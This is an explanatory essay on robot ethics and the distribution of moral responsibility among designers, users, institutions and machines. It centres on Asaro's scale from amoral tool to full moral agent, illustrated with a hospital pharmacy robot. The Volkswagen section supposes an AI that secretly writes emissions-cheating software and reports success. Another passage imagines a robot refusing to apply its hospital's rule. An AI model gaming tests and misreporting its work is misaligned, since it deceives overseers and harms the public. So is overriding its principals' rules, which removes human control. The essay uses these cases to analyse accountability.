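# Robots as socio-technical systems and the continuum of moral agency

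## Agents, tools and responsibility: the terms of the question

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people should build and use robots, how robots should behave, and how people should treat them. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) uses "robot" to mean a physical machine that takes in information through sensors and exerts force on the world through actuators such as grippers and wheels. This includes self-driving cars, pilotless aircraft, and factory arms that follow a fixed script. Many of these machines work close to people and can injure them, so much of the field deals with who should be held responsible when they do.

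*What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) begins with a robot that has received conflicting orders from two people. The robot could obey its owner, the person with more social power, or the person making the more ethical request. It could also follow the person it likes better, or do whatever serves its own interests.

Suppose a robot is given conflicting orders, obeys the wrong person, and somebody gets hurt. The person who gave the order is an obvious candidate for blame. But a robot is a built system, as Asaro points out, and its designers have to choose how it will settle such conflicts, so they may be to blame too. If the robot learned how to rank orders through training, the designers are still responsible for how well the training method works. Asaro accepts that a robot might one day develop so far that its makers are no longer responsible for it, much as parents stop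 being responsible for a child who has grown up. Much of the dispute is about whether a robot can be something between a tool and a fully responsible agent.

### Agents and patients

A causal agent is anything whose behaviour makes a difference to what happens, whether or not it chooses, so every robot is a causal agent. A moral agent is a being whose choices people can judge right or wrong. On Asaro's account, a moral agent uses a system of ethics in choosing what to do and what not to do. The agent is immoral if it chooses badly, goes against its own system, or follows a system that is illegitimate or substandard. A person who aims a lawnmower at a neighbour is immoral, for example. An agent is amoral if it makes no choice, as with a runaway lawnmower, or if it uses no ethical system.

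Asaro's account contains two tests for moral agency, because he also says that people do not generally regard robots as moral agents, in the sense that they do not hold robots responsible. The two tests can give different results for the same robot. A robot with built-in ethical rules might count as using a system of ethics, if selecting an action by those rules is a kind of choosing, even if nobody thought it made sense to blame the robot. Two writers who disagree about whether some robot could be a moral agent may simply be applying different tests.

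A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Müller gives the example of simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices, which are patients but not agents. He adds that philosophers normally take every agent to be a patient as well. Robots raise some doubt about that assumption, because a machine that reasoned competently about ethics but felt nothing would be hard to wrong, even if it counted as an agent.

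### What responsibility requires

In ordinary speech, "responsible" has several meanings. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish three of them using the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, breaking the tube and killing colleagues, she is causally responsible for the deaths. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that blame or punishment would be justified, whether or not anyone blames or punishes her. She also has role responsibility, the duties that come with her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

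Accountability and legal liability are two further concepts. Helen Nissenbaum, whose work on computing is covered at length in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), uses "accountability" for a practice in which everyone connected with an outcome has to answer for it. She contrasts this with liability, which is about finding someone to blame and to compensate the victims. Once a court has found that person, the others may go free. The legal duty to pay need not match moral fault. A company may owe damages for a robot that none of its engineers built carelessly, and an engineer may deserve blame that no court will assign. Asaro accepts that moral and legal responsibility differ but recommends starting from the law, partly because courts can settle cases even when philosophers disagree about moral theory.

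Most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions, according to the Stanford entry. The person must have helped cause the outcome and had some control over it. She must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences of her actions. And she must have acted freely, since people tend to excuse those who had no other choice.

A machine can undermine each of these conditions for responsibility. Asaro imagines a hospital robot that dispenses drugs and, when supplies run low, has to weigh one patient's need against another's. Suppose the robot passes over a patient, who then dies. The nurse on duty only let the machine run, and the programmers wrote its ranking rule years earlier without ever meeting the patient, so any one person's causal link to the death is indirect and weak. The nurse sees the robot's output but not the computation behind it, so she has little way to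 tell a bad ranking from a good one. And if the hospital set up the robot so that she could not override it, she was not free to do otherwise.

A well-known military case illustrates the problem with knowledge. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because their captains believed that its automated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked. A simpler device, the alcohol lock, illustrates the loss of freedom. It keeps a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test, which leaves the driver hardly any choice.

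### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The problem of many hands arises when so many people have contributed to a harm that it is very hard to say who is responsible for what. The phrase apparently goes back to a 1980 article by Dennis Thompson on public officials, and Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. The classic computing case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Its history includes software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them. Lauwaert and Oimann treat many hands as a problem of knowledge, in which several people are to blame but it is difficult to find out which ones and how much. That seems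 right for the Therac-25, but it fits less well with the cases that interest the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which several people's morally neutral actions add up to a harm. In those cases, we might know exactly who did what and still find nobody to blame.

The computer scientist Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create responsibility gaps, cases in which a machine causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be fairly held responsible. He assumes that responsibility requires control. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from maker to user by setting out what the device will do. The user then answers for normal operation and the maker for defects. A machine that goes on learning after delivery changes its own rules of behaviour, so no manual can set them out in advance, and neither party has enough control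 to be fairly blamed. Matthias gives the example of a Mars rover that photographs the terrain it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and steers by those records. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command to do so, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the decision rested on data the rover gathered on Mars. He thinks better engineering cannot eliminate such accidents, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to learn.

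Matthias accepts that society sometimes blames nobody for a loss and shares the cost. One of his examples is a remote-controlled rover that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. But he worries that learning machines will make blameless harm common and bring it into everyday life. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child.

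The premise about control is the weakest part of Matthias's argument. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car but knew the risk and chose to drive anyway, which they consider enough for moral responsibility. By the same reasoning, a person who puts a self-driving car on the road can be responsible for a particular accident that nobody could have predicted, because that person knows roughly what kinds of accident the car can cause. Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge that a responsibility gap may remain where even the kind of harm was unforeseeable. AIBO's gallop may be such a case, or it may be something that a maker of learning toys should have foreseen. Matthias also mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he concludes too quickly that if nobody is to blame, nobody ought to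 pay.

### Two senses of autonomy

Matthias calls his machines autonomous in the sense that they act without human intervention, which is operational autonomy. Under a definition from the University of Queensland, this kind of autonomy is also a relation between a machine and its human operator, comes in degrees, and can vary by function. A vacuuming robot, for example, may navigate a flat on its own but still need somebody to empty it.

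Moral autonomy is the ability to govern one's conduct by reasons that one can examine and accept or reject. Philosophers mean this when they treat autonomy as a basis for responsibility. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, describe engineers' use of "autonomy" as empirical and descriptive, and its use for human beings as normative. Müller concludes that a system can have a good deal of technical autonomy without raising any question of responsibility.

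People easily confuse operational autonomy with moral autonomy when they argue about robots. For example, someone might argue that a drone must answer for a strike because it acted autonomously and autonomous agents answer for what they do. This conclusion does not follow, because the drone acted autonomously only in the operational sense, while the claim that autonomous agents answer for what they do is plausible only for moral autonomy. People also make the opposite mistake when they infer from a robot's lack of moral autonomy that a human must have been in control of it, since a machine that cannot weigh reasons can still do things that nobody directed.

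A robot can become more independent without becoming more morally mature. The two are easy to confuse because people speak of both kinds of autonomy in degrees. Engineers can rate one robot as more autonomous than another, and most people think an adult is more autonomous than a child. A delivery robot that runs for a year without supervision has become more reliable, but it may be no closer to examining its reasons than it was on the first day.

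### Socio-technical systems

The term "socio-technical system" comes from research on British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a research body in London, was looking for ways to raise productivity without much new capital. Coal was the country's main source of power, but mechanisation had not brought the newly nationalised industry the expected gains, and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that men working the Haighmoor seam had organised the work in a new way.

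Mechanised "longwall" mining had broken the job into single tasks, one man to each, under supervisors who had become coercive. In the Haighmoor seam, improved roof control allowed miners to work a shorter face, where small groups swapped roles and shifts and largely ran themselves. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that he and Bamforth concluded that work could be organised around machinery in more than one way, so researchers had to study the people and the equipment together. They also concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction both depended on how well the two fitted each other.

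Trist wanted to know why some pits worked better than others. His unit of study was a group of people doing a job with machines, and the idea included no theory of blame. Writers on robots have since made the socio-technical system a unit of moral assessment. In this sense, it is an arrangement of hardware, software, people, rules and organisations that together produce an outcome. Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, includes design choices, organisational incentives, user practices and regulation, and argues that ethics should rarely judge the robot or its software in isolation. Philosophers have rival theories of how the parts act together.

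Asaro uses the term in this way. If an automated car carries a fugitive across a state line, or contains parts that infringe a patent, nobody would hold the car responsible for breaking the law. In such cases, he says, responsibility extends beyond the machine to its designers, manufacturers and users.

### Instrument or moral agent

It is less clear what this implies about the robot itself. On one of two opposing views, a robot is only an instrument. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) sets out the corresponding rule that the operator is responsible for what a tool does, and the manufacturer is sometimes responsible when the tool departs from its specification. The philosopher David Gunkel calls this the instrumental theory. Deborah Johnson gives this view a philosophical basis. She argues that computers have no mental states or purposes of their own, and that what looks like purpose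 in them reflects the intentions of designers and users. In her view, calling computers moral agents would draw attention away from those people. Joanna Bryson also wants robots to remain tools, but she argues from policy. She thinks people may well be able to build machines with the capacities of a moral agent, but sees no coherent reason why they should.

Others argue that some robots could be full moral agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested in 1997 that people could hold a computer morally responsible if it had beliefs about its own beliefs and desires, and he gave HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example. John Sullins requires less. He considers a robot a moral agent if no other agent directly controls it, if its behaviour looks intentional at a suitable level of description, and if it fills a role with duties that it appears to understand.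 On his account, a robot that could do everything a human nurse does and understood its place in the health system would be a full moral agent. His first condition requires only operational autonomy, so the case for moral agency has to rest on intentions and understanding, and critics deny that machines have either.

Asaro's continuum runs between these views, from amoral tools to fully autonomous moral agents. He compares agents in the middle to children, who cannot sign contracts and whom adults hold only partly responsible. He also warns that people who credit robots with moral agency too early may use the robots to escape responsibility for their own actions.

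He claims that machines, people and institutions produce outcomes together and should be morally evaluated together. He also claims that a robot can have more or less moral agency of its own. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, as Johnson does. She holds that designer, artefact and user are all at work in an action and all deserve moral evaluation, but she denies that the artefact is a moral agent to any degree.

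## Asaro's scale from amoral tool to full moral agent

Asaro's paper appeared in *Ethics in Robotics* (2006), a special issue of the International Review of Information Ethics, alongside a paper by John Sullins on when a robot counts as a moral agent. Asaro says in an interview, *Military Robots and Just War Theory* (2010), that he was invited to write the paper because of *Love Machine* (2001), his documentary about social and emotional robots. While preparing the paper, he read Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach on artificial moral agents, or machines that make moral decisions, and thought researchers in the field were neglecting the physical side of robots. He wanted rules and policies that would keep real robots from harming real people, rather than a robot ethics that became a way of working out ethical problems on computers.

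There are two versions of the paper. The later one cites work that Asaro published in 2007 and 2008, and is probably the first chapter of *Ethics and Robotics* (2009), edited by Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg. Most of the wording is the same, but a few of the additions affect how one should read the scale.

### One question about responsibility

According to Asaro, "ethics in robotics" can mean three things. The first is the ethics of people who act through or alongside robots, where only the people are ethical agents. The second is the ethics of the robot's own conduct, which includes the practical problem of designing a robot to act ethically and the theoretical problem of whether a robot could truly be an ethical agent. The third is the ethics of relations between people and robots. Here Asaro asks whether people may create robotic soldiers or nurses, whether it would be wrong to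 build a sophisticated robot without ethical reasoning, and whether robots should have rights.

He treats all three as parts of a single problem of how to distribute moral responsibility when people and robots act together, and how to regulate what they do. His hospital robot shows why the three are hard to treat separately. Whether the hospital acts well in using the robot depends partly on how the robot selects patients. How well the robot needs to select them depends on whether a pharmacist checks the result. And if people came to think the robot itself deserved blame for a bad selection, they might blame the pharmacist and the manufacturer less.

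Asaro thinks a robot ethic should above all prevent harm. Settling the moral status of robots, resolving human dilemmas and resolving disputes between moral theories are secondary. Robots already in use raise urgent practical problems, whereas he expects truly autonomous artificial moral agents to remain a difficult challenge for the foreseeable future. In the journal version, he doubts that a satisfactory line between conscious and non-conscious things would simplify the ethics, but in the later version he allows that it might.

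To prevent harm, a simple robot only has to be safe in the way any mass-produced product should be, but a more complex one needs control systems that block obvious dangers. If a robot takes part in social life, people might expect it not to lie, cheat or steal, and it would then need some social and moral intelligence. So although Asaro treats moral status as secondary to preventing harm, his concern with harm leads him to consider robots that reason about ethics.

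### The five positions

Asaro describes five kinds of robot along his continuum. Versions of the pharmacy robot can illustrate all five, although he does not place it on the scale himself and says only that it could serve patients in order of arrival or according to need.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has 10 doses left and 14 patients arrive during the night, each needing one dose. Six are severely ill, and the drug lowers each one's risk of dying from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. The other eight are mildly ill, and the drug lowers each one's risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

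Amoral robots are extensions of the people who use them, like guns and cars. One example is a pharmacy robot made up of a locked cabinet and a mechanical arm. The pharmacist picks ten patients and enters their names, and the arm fetches the doses. She or her hospital supplies the ethical standard, and they are responsible for the selection. The manufacturer is responsible for the engineering, for example if the arm fetches the wrong drug. Asaro thinks the ethical questions are basically about human beings, though he notes that the technology can obscure people's role.

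Robots with moral significance do no moral reasoning, but the situations they act in make their decisions morally important. In the later version, Asaro gives the example of several dying patients and one remaining dose of a life-saving medicine. The choice of who receives it is serious whether people roll dice, apply a principle or leave it to a robot.

A pharmacy robot that serves patients first come, first served belongs here. Suppose the last four patients to arrive get nothing, and they include three of the six severely ill patients and one who is mildly ill. The expected number of deaths is (3 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.50) + (7 × 0.05) + (1 × 0.10), or 2.25. The hospital chose the queue as its standard, so the hospital and the robot's designers are responsible for the outcome. Asaro makes this point in the later version by comparing robots with hurricanes. A hurricane that kills people is an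 act of nature, but robots are artificial, so their designers and users have responsibilities. He also mentions automatic systems in medicine, manufacturing and aviation that override unsafe commands, although only their designers and users recognise what is at stake.

Asaro calls this a simplistic kind of moral agency, which is hard to reconcile with his definitions. He defines an agent that uses no ethical system as amoral, and a robot that only reads arrival times uses none. His later remark that morality is about the decision-maker rather than the outcome adds to the inconsistency. It would be more consistent to call the robot an amoral agent with a morally important job.

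Robots with moral intelligence have a built-in ethical system, which might assign values to outcomes or follow principles. It is meant to produce better decisions than dice or a rigid policy would. Suppose the hospital replaces the queue with a fixed rule of need, under which severely ill patients come first and mildly ill patients follow in order of arrival. All six severely ill patients and four of the mildly ill ones now get the drug. Expected deaths fall to (6 × 0.10) + (4 × 0.05) + (4 × 0.10), or 1.2.

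Asaro asks whose ethical system such a robot uses, for what purpose and in whose interests. Someone at the hospital had to decide that severity counts and that having young children, for example, does not. Reasonable people disagree about how to allocate scarce medicine, and a robot that follows an established policy enforces the morality behind it. Asaro therefore compares building the robot to adopting a policy in an institution. People can challenge the policy and hold the institution and the robot's makers accountable for it.

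Robots with dynamic moral intelligence can learn new ethical lessons, develop their moral sense or even evolve their own ethical systems. Asaro thought a rudimentary form of this was possible with the technology of 2006. Suppose the pharmacy robot analyses several hundred past cases and finds that, for severely ill patients who have had symptoms for more than five days, the drug lowers the risk of dying only from 50 to 48 per cent. Two of tonight's patients are in this group. The robot revises its rule and gives their doses to two mildly ill patients, for whom the drug does slightly more good.

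The robot now treats the patients who benefit most instead of those in greatest need. Nobody at the hospital decided on that change, but the designers decided that the robot should learn from death rates. If they had trained it on pharmacists' past choices, it might have kept treating the sickest patients first. Asaro still holds the designers responsible for how well it learns. He does not think such a robot is a fully autonomous moral agent, and says that dynamic moral intelligence is just a more sophisticated type of moral intelligence.

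Fully autonomous moral agents might need consciousness, self-awareness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the ability to evaluate their own ethical system and judgements. Such a pharmacy robot could ask whether counting deaths is the right way to share out a drug. It might decide that the hospital owes something to the two patients it passed over, and refuse to apply the revised rule. The ethical standard would then be the robot's own, in the sense that it could examine and reject it. The robot would be responsible for its actions, should face justice for wrongdoing, and would have rights to life and liberty. Its makers might no longer be responsible for what it did, but the hospital presumably would still have to answer for putting it in charge of the pharmacy.

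In the example, replacing the queue with a rule based on need prevents about one death, and learning from past cases may prevent a few more over many nights. Full agency would not necessarily prevent more deaths, because a robot that can reject its rule might do better or worse than one that cannot. So Asaro's concern with preventing harm is a reason to give some robots moral intelligence, but not much of a reason to build fully autonomous moral agents.

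### The precedent of children

Asaro cites society's treatment of children as evidence of positions between the two extremes. Children cannot sign contracts or buy tobacco or alcohol, and in the later version he adds that they may not drive. He calls these intermediate agents quasi-moral agents and thinks exploring them through robots could help people refine their ideas about morality.

Each of these rules covers a particular activity. In most American states a sixteen-year-old can get a driving licence but has to wait until twenty-one to buy alcohol. That looks more like a set of permissions granted at different times than movement along a single line. The comparison may still suit robots, since a pharmacy robot could be able to ration one drug competently but useless at everything else.

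The precedent of children is better evidence of how people treat partial agents than of what makes an agent partial, because adults restrict children for several reasons, including to protect them, and not all of those reasons concern moral agency. Philosophers still dispute whether a robot could be a partial agent for the same reasons a child is.

### The warning against calling robots moral agents too early

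Asaro thinks people will be strongly tempted to escape responsibility by treating robots as moral agents too early. Institutional policies already protect people in a similar way, because someone who follows one can say she was only following the rules. This helps her deal with people who object to the result in a particular case, and makes it easier for her to act against her own judgement. Asaro mentions a fear that such habits will produce a population of amoral "robopaths", a term he takes from a 1972 book by Lewis Yablonsky.

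In the pharmacy, for example, the pharmacist can tell an untreated patient's family that the patient ranked eleventh, and the family can still complain to the hospital about how it ranks patients. But if everyone considered the robot responsible for the ranking, the hospital could tell the family to blame the robot, which has no money to compensate them and probably does not care about being blamed.

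Asaro makes the warning more prominent in the later version by putting it in the abstract. He also expands his explanation of why people do not generally consider robots moral agents, adding that people do not owe robots rights connected to moral responsibility, besides not holding them responsible. This gives people another reason to be careful, because treating a robot as a moral agent could mean owing it rights as well as blaming it.

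Asaro also worries that robots might acquire the characteristics of full moral agents before people are ready to recognize them as such. A morally intelligent robot could begin to question why people treat it differently from other moral agents, and demand rights. Asaro notes that such robots might not deserve rights under human theories of moral agency, and might not accept the reasons people gave them. He compares their situation to that of oppressed groups who had to fight for their rights. But those groups were entitled to their rights before they demanded them, and a robot's demand would not show that it was entitled to any, especially if somebody had programmed the robot to make it.

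Asaro has since spoken of machines in more sceptical terms. In HuffPost's *Experts Weigh In On Autonomous Weapons*, he says that autonomous weapons and similar systems are "not really legal and moral agents in the way that humans are". He is blunter in a panel discussion reported in Stanford CIS's *Will Science Fiction Become the New Reality?*, saying that machines are not legal or moral agents and that giving robots responsibilities or rights they do not deserve could cause problems for society. These brief remarks are compatible with a scale that places current robots near the bottom. But they count against the view, found in some surveys of the debate, that Asaro considers existing robots to be moral agents to a limited extent.

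### Limited tasks and the moral Turing test

Asaro advises engineers against trying to build a machine that can reason about any moral problem, although his scale might seem to suggest that goal. One idea he criticizes is the "moral Turing test", which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In the moral version, they talk only about morality, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably identify it.

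Asaro thinks that this approach leads back to familiar arguments about abstract moral theories and disembodied minds. He acknowledges that Allen had moved on by 2005, when Allen and two other colleagues compared "top-down" methods, which start with ethical principles, with "bottom-up" methods, which start with training, and favoured combining them. But Asaro objects that they were still aiming for a general-purpose moral reasoner, a goal so abstract that it is hard to know where to begin. The test still has defenders, including Bohn, who published a further defence, *The Moral Turing Test*, in 2025. The pharmacy example partly supports Asaro. A robot could talk impressively about fairness and still misread a patient's chart, and a robot with a good rule for rationing drugs might be unable to talk at all.

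Asaro advises researchers to look for real moral problems in limited task domains and avoid toy problems and "moral micro-worlds". He expects engineers to build ethics into robots when society pressures them to, and the resulting systems to reason morally only about their own tasks. The most urgent cases are in medicine, policing and war, where dilemmas are a regular part of the job.

A robot's job can be morally difficult without needing the most advanced technology. A self-driving car needs advanced sensors and processors, but Asaro considers it morally simple because nobody should get hurt if the car is well designed and works as intended. He presumes that traffic laws do not directly conflict with one another. That may be wrong, since a driver sometimes has to cross a solid line to give a cyclist enough room. Still, a pharmacy robot faces a problem of social justice whenever a drug runs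 low, even when the robot works perfectly.

By 2010 Asaro also had doubts about building ethical rules into robots for a single task. Speaking about military robots, he complained that some designers treated ethical rules as "black boxes" that a robot could follow without considering the context. People, he said, consider different perspectives and alternatives before deciding what is right in a given situation. He recommended helping robot operators make better decisions. A pharmacy robot designed this way would show the pharmacist each patient's risk of dying and how reliable the estimate was, and would leave the choice to her. It would be an amoral tool on Asaro's scale, but it might prevent more deaths than a robot with moral intelligence.

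### What the scale leaves open

Asaro says he has no space for substantial solutions and is trying to state the problems clearly. He offers no way of measuring where a robot is on the scale, and it can be hard to tell even which of the five descriptions fits. The queue and the rule of need are both fixed policies, one sorting fourteen names by arrival time and the other by severity. If the robot that sorts by severity has moral intelligence and the other does not, the reason might be that severity is morally relevant, in which case a hospital could move its robot up the scale by changing the column it sorts by. Or the reason might be that the second robot's reasoning is more sophisticated, but then it is unclear that this change would move the robot at all.

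Asaro also does not say how far along the scale a robot has to be before it shares in the blame, or before its makers are free of it. In a footnote in the later version, he writes that responsibility can be divided between humans and their technologies. His example is a mechanical failure in an aircraft, which may be the fault of a part, its design, its maintenance or some combination. He adds that people rarely ascribe moral responsibility to mechanisms, so the part's share seems to be only causal. For practical purposes, he recommends legal liability as a framework, partly because he thinks it can deal with quasi-moral agents.

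Full moral agency is the least definite point on Asaro's scale. He writes that it "might require any number of further elements", but does not say which of the elements he lists are necessary or whether any combination would be enough. The elements also differ in kind, since the ability to feel pain relates to whether others can wrong a robot, while the ability to evaluate its own ethical system relates to how it chooses. Asaro gives no way to decide whether a pharmacy robot that could criticise its own rule but felt nothing would be closer to full moral agency than one that suffered but could not question its rule.

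## How people, machines and institutions act together

Asaro calls robots socio-technical systems but says little about how their parts combine to produce an action. He hints at an answer mainly in a footnote on the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people", which he considers only partly correct. He cites the French sociologist Bruno Latour for the view that it takes people plus guns to kill. Several philosophers have since offered less radical accounts of what a machine contributes to an action.

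### The gun and the person holding it

In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour discusses the dispute over whether guns kill people. Supporters of gun control say they do, meaning that a gun can turn an angry but law-abiding citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that a gun is a neutral tool, and that a murderer without one would only be slower and messier. Latour admits to caricaturing both sides. He objects that both sides treat the person and the gun as having a fixed character before they come together.

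In Latour's account, a man who wants to hurt somebody but cannot, perhaps because he is too weak, picks up a gun. He may then carry out his original plan, using the gun merely as a tool, or he may drift into the use the gun was designed for. Most often, Latour thinks, he acquires a goal that neither he nor the gun had before. For example, he only wanted to injure his enemy, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. Many guns are designed for killing, however, so this example fits a drift into the gun's purpose at least as well as it fits a new goal.

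The gun changes too, since a sporting gun becomes a weapon when somebody aims it at a person. Latour concludes that the actor is a new one made up of the citizen and the gun. He uses the word "actant" for anything that plays a part in an action, human or not, and says actants must share responsibility for what happens.

Latour applies the same reasoning to large systems. The headline "man flies" leaves out the airports, launch pads and ticket counters. As he writes, "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." People overlook most of these parts while everything works. Nobody at a lecture thinks about the overhead projector until it breaks down. Then repairers gather round it and the audience sees how many components it has. Similarly, if a delivery robot got stuck in a hospital lift, the staff would soon learn about the lift's control software, the maintenance contract and the technician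 who services it.

Latour is persuasive about how much actions depend on things, but less persuasive when he likens things to people. The man with the gun comes to want something he did not want before, whereas the gun never wanted anything and only its use changes. Latour makes the two changes look alike by using the word "goal" for both, although he remarks that engineers would call a gun's goals functions. The gun's role in the action also does not mean that it shares responsibility, because something can be necessary for an action without being answerable for it. Blame was probably not his main interest. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he says he wants to show ways of escaping the division of the world into humans and non-humans.

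### Artefacts that shape perception and choice

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek also thinks that artefacts take part in human action, but according to Brey's *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (2014), he rejects Latour's symmetry between people and things. Verbeek describes artefacts as "active mediators" that help shape how people perceive the world and act in it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A search engine does this by ranking pages, since most people look only at the first few. Obstetric ultrasound, which Verbeek has written about, has a more serious effect, because a scan can show parents an abnormality they would otherwise have discovered at birth, and they then have to decide what to do about it.

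A care robot could influence which patients a nurse attends to. Suppose it checks on patients at night and gives her a list ranked by risk of falling. She visits those at the top, and a frightened patient who is unlikely to fall waits until morning. Nobody told her to neglect him, but the list drew her attention to patients who might fall and away from his fear.

Verbeek holds that intention itself is spread across person and thing. This could mean that an artefact helps determine what a person intends. The nurse's case supports that reading, since she would not have set out for bed four without the list. It could also mean that part of the intention is in the robot, which is harder to defend. The nurse can say why she went to bed four and can change her mind, whereas the robot has only computed a ranking that its designers thought useful. She also has some freedom in how she uses the list,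 and could start from the bottom or look for patients steady enough to walk to the day room.

In 2004 Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson argued that artefacts have intentional states of their own because they are directed at things outside themselves, as a telephone is directed at fingers and ears. Brey replies, using a distinction from the philosopher John Searle, that a speed bump has derived intentionality. It is directed at cars only because people built it to slow them down. The speed bump has no beliefs or desires, so the intention to slow cars belongs to the designers and traffic controllers.

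### The Volkswagen emissions software

Johnson later distinguished more sharply between what artefacts do and what people intend. *AI, agency and responsibility* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2018) uses the Volkswagen emissions fraud to make this distinction. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that used sensors to detect an emissions test. During a test, the software adjusted the valves and catalytic converters to reduce emissions. On the road it switched this equipment off, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

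The software had what Johnson and Verdicchio call causal agency, because the fraud could not have happened without it. But nobody suggested blaming the software. The public was angry at the engineers and top managers, who also had intentional agency, the capacity to act on intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that looking at either kind of agency alone leaves out how the people and the software worked together. The software carried out the engineers' plan and also helped to shape it.

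Johnson and Verdicchio therefore attribute the fraud to a "triadic agency" of user, designer and artefact. The user, in their sense, is whoever commissions the artefact, here Volkswagen's management rather than the driver. Management wanted a car that would meet both its performance targets and the EPA's standards. The engineers took on the task and wrote the software, which then made the cars pass the EPA's tests. Management claimed that the engineers had cheated on their own initiative because they were afraid to report that the engines could not meet the standards. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that management had set those goals and created a company culture in which engineers feared failure.

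Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI and tells it to pass the emissions test without making the car more expensive. The AI reports success, but the EPA later finds that the AI has written much the same cheating software as the engineers did. Although the AI is now the designer, Johnson and Verdicchio say that it still has only causal agency, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent, and that management is the only member of the triad with intentions.

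But management did not write the software and may not have expected it. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore look at a second triad, the one that produced the AI, in which management is again the user, human software engineers are the designers, and their programming tools are the artefacts. One can ask whether management wanted an AI that would solve problems regardless of the law, or whether the engineers failed to ask if it had to obey the law. Even if a superintelligent machine one day filled all three roles, Johnson and Verdicchio would trace the history back to people who had delegated something to a machine.

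They give two reasons for holding only people responsible. The first is that the AI is software running on a computer and software has no intentions, though they concede they have no decisive evidence against the view that computation could produce a mind. The second is practical. They see responsibility as a way of motivating people to behave well, so it belongs with those who can make bad outcomes less likely. The second argument is stronger, and it does not depend on whether computers can think.

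Johnson and Verdicchio's triad is incomplete because it leaves out the EPA. The software could cheat on the official test only because the test differed from ordinary driving in ways that sensors could detect, and this counted as cheating only because rules prohibited it. They mention both the rules and the company's culture, but their model does not include either as a separate element.

### Moral factors

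Brey wants to recognise the influence of artefacts without calling them agents. He uses "moral factor" for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or how people behave. A speed bump and a police officer who waves down speeding drivers are both moral factors in road safety. The speed bump is an intentional factor, while a pothole that happens to slow drivers down is an accidental one. Factors can also be negative, such as oil that somebody pours on the road to cause a crash. Some factors change what people do, as a seat-belt warning does, while others affect the outcome directly, as a computer network does when it gives extra bandwidth to random users.

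Brey holds that a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, is subject to other people's moral expectations, and is responsible for its actions. He accepts that one could redefine the term to include speed bumps, but thinks this would obscure more than it clarified. People can argue with a driver, persuade her or blame her, but they can change what a speed bump does only by rebuilding or removing it.

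Latour describes a car that cannot move unless the driver is wearing a seat belt. A police officer watching from the pavement would see a driver and a car that together obey the law, but could not tell whether the driver's habits or the car's wiring produced this result. Brey would answer that the difference appears when someone tries to change the result, because they can reason with a careless driver but not with a faulty sensor.

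He therefore separates "structural ethics", which is about finding better arrangements of people and things, from "individual ethics", which is about judging people and appealing to them to act differently. If a delivery robot keeps blocking a hospital corridor, a structural response might be to give it a new route, while an individual response might be to ask the nurses to stop leaving beds there.

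The distinction between intentional and accidental factors works poorly for robots that learn. Brey counts an artefact as an accidental factor if neither its designers nor its users intended its effect. Suppose a delivery robot learns to save time by speeding past the beds of confused elderly patients. It would be an accidental factor in their safety, like a pothole, even though its designers intended it to learn and to save time.

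### Working with a robot

A delivery robot can finish a job while its supervisor does something else, whereas a person has to aim a gun. The philosopher Sven Nyholm describes such robots as acting in collaboration with people and under their supervision. The people set the goals, keep watch and step in when necessary, and the robot has limited agency within that arrangement.

In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) asks how much of human collaboration a robot can manage. His example is two men lifting a piano onto a truck. On his theory, they act jointly because each acts intentionally, believes the other is doing his part, and aims at the same result, and each knows all this about the other. Each man's aim must also depend on the other's. Two soldiers who fire at the same drone do not meet this condition if either could destroy it alone and would try to do so regardless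 of what the other did.

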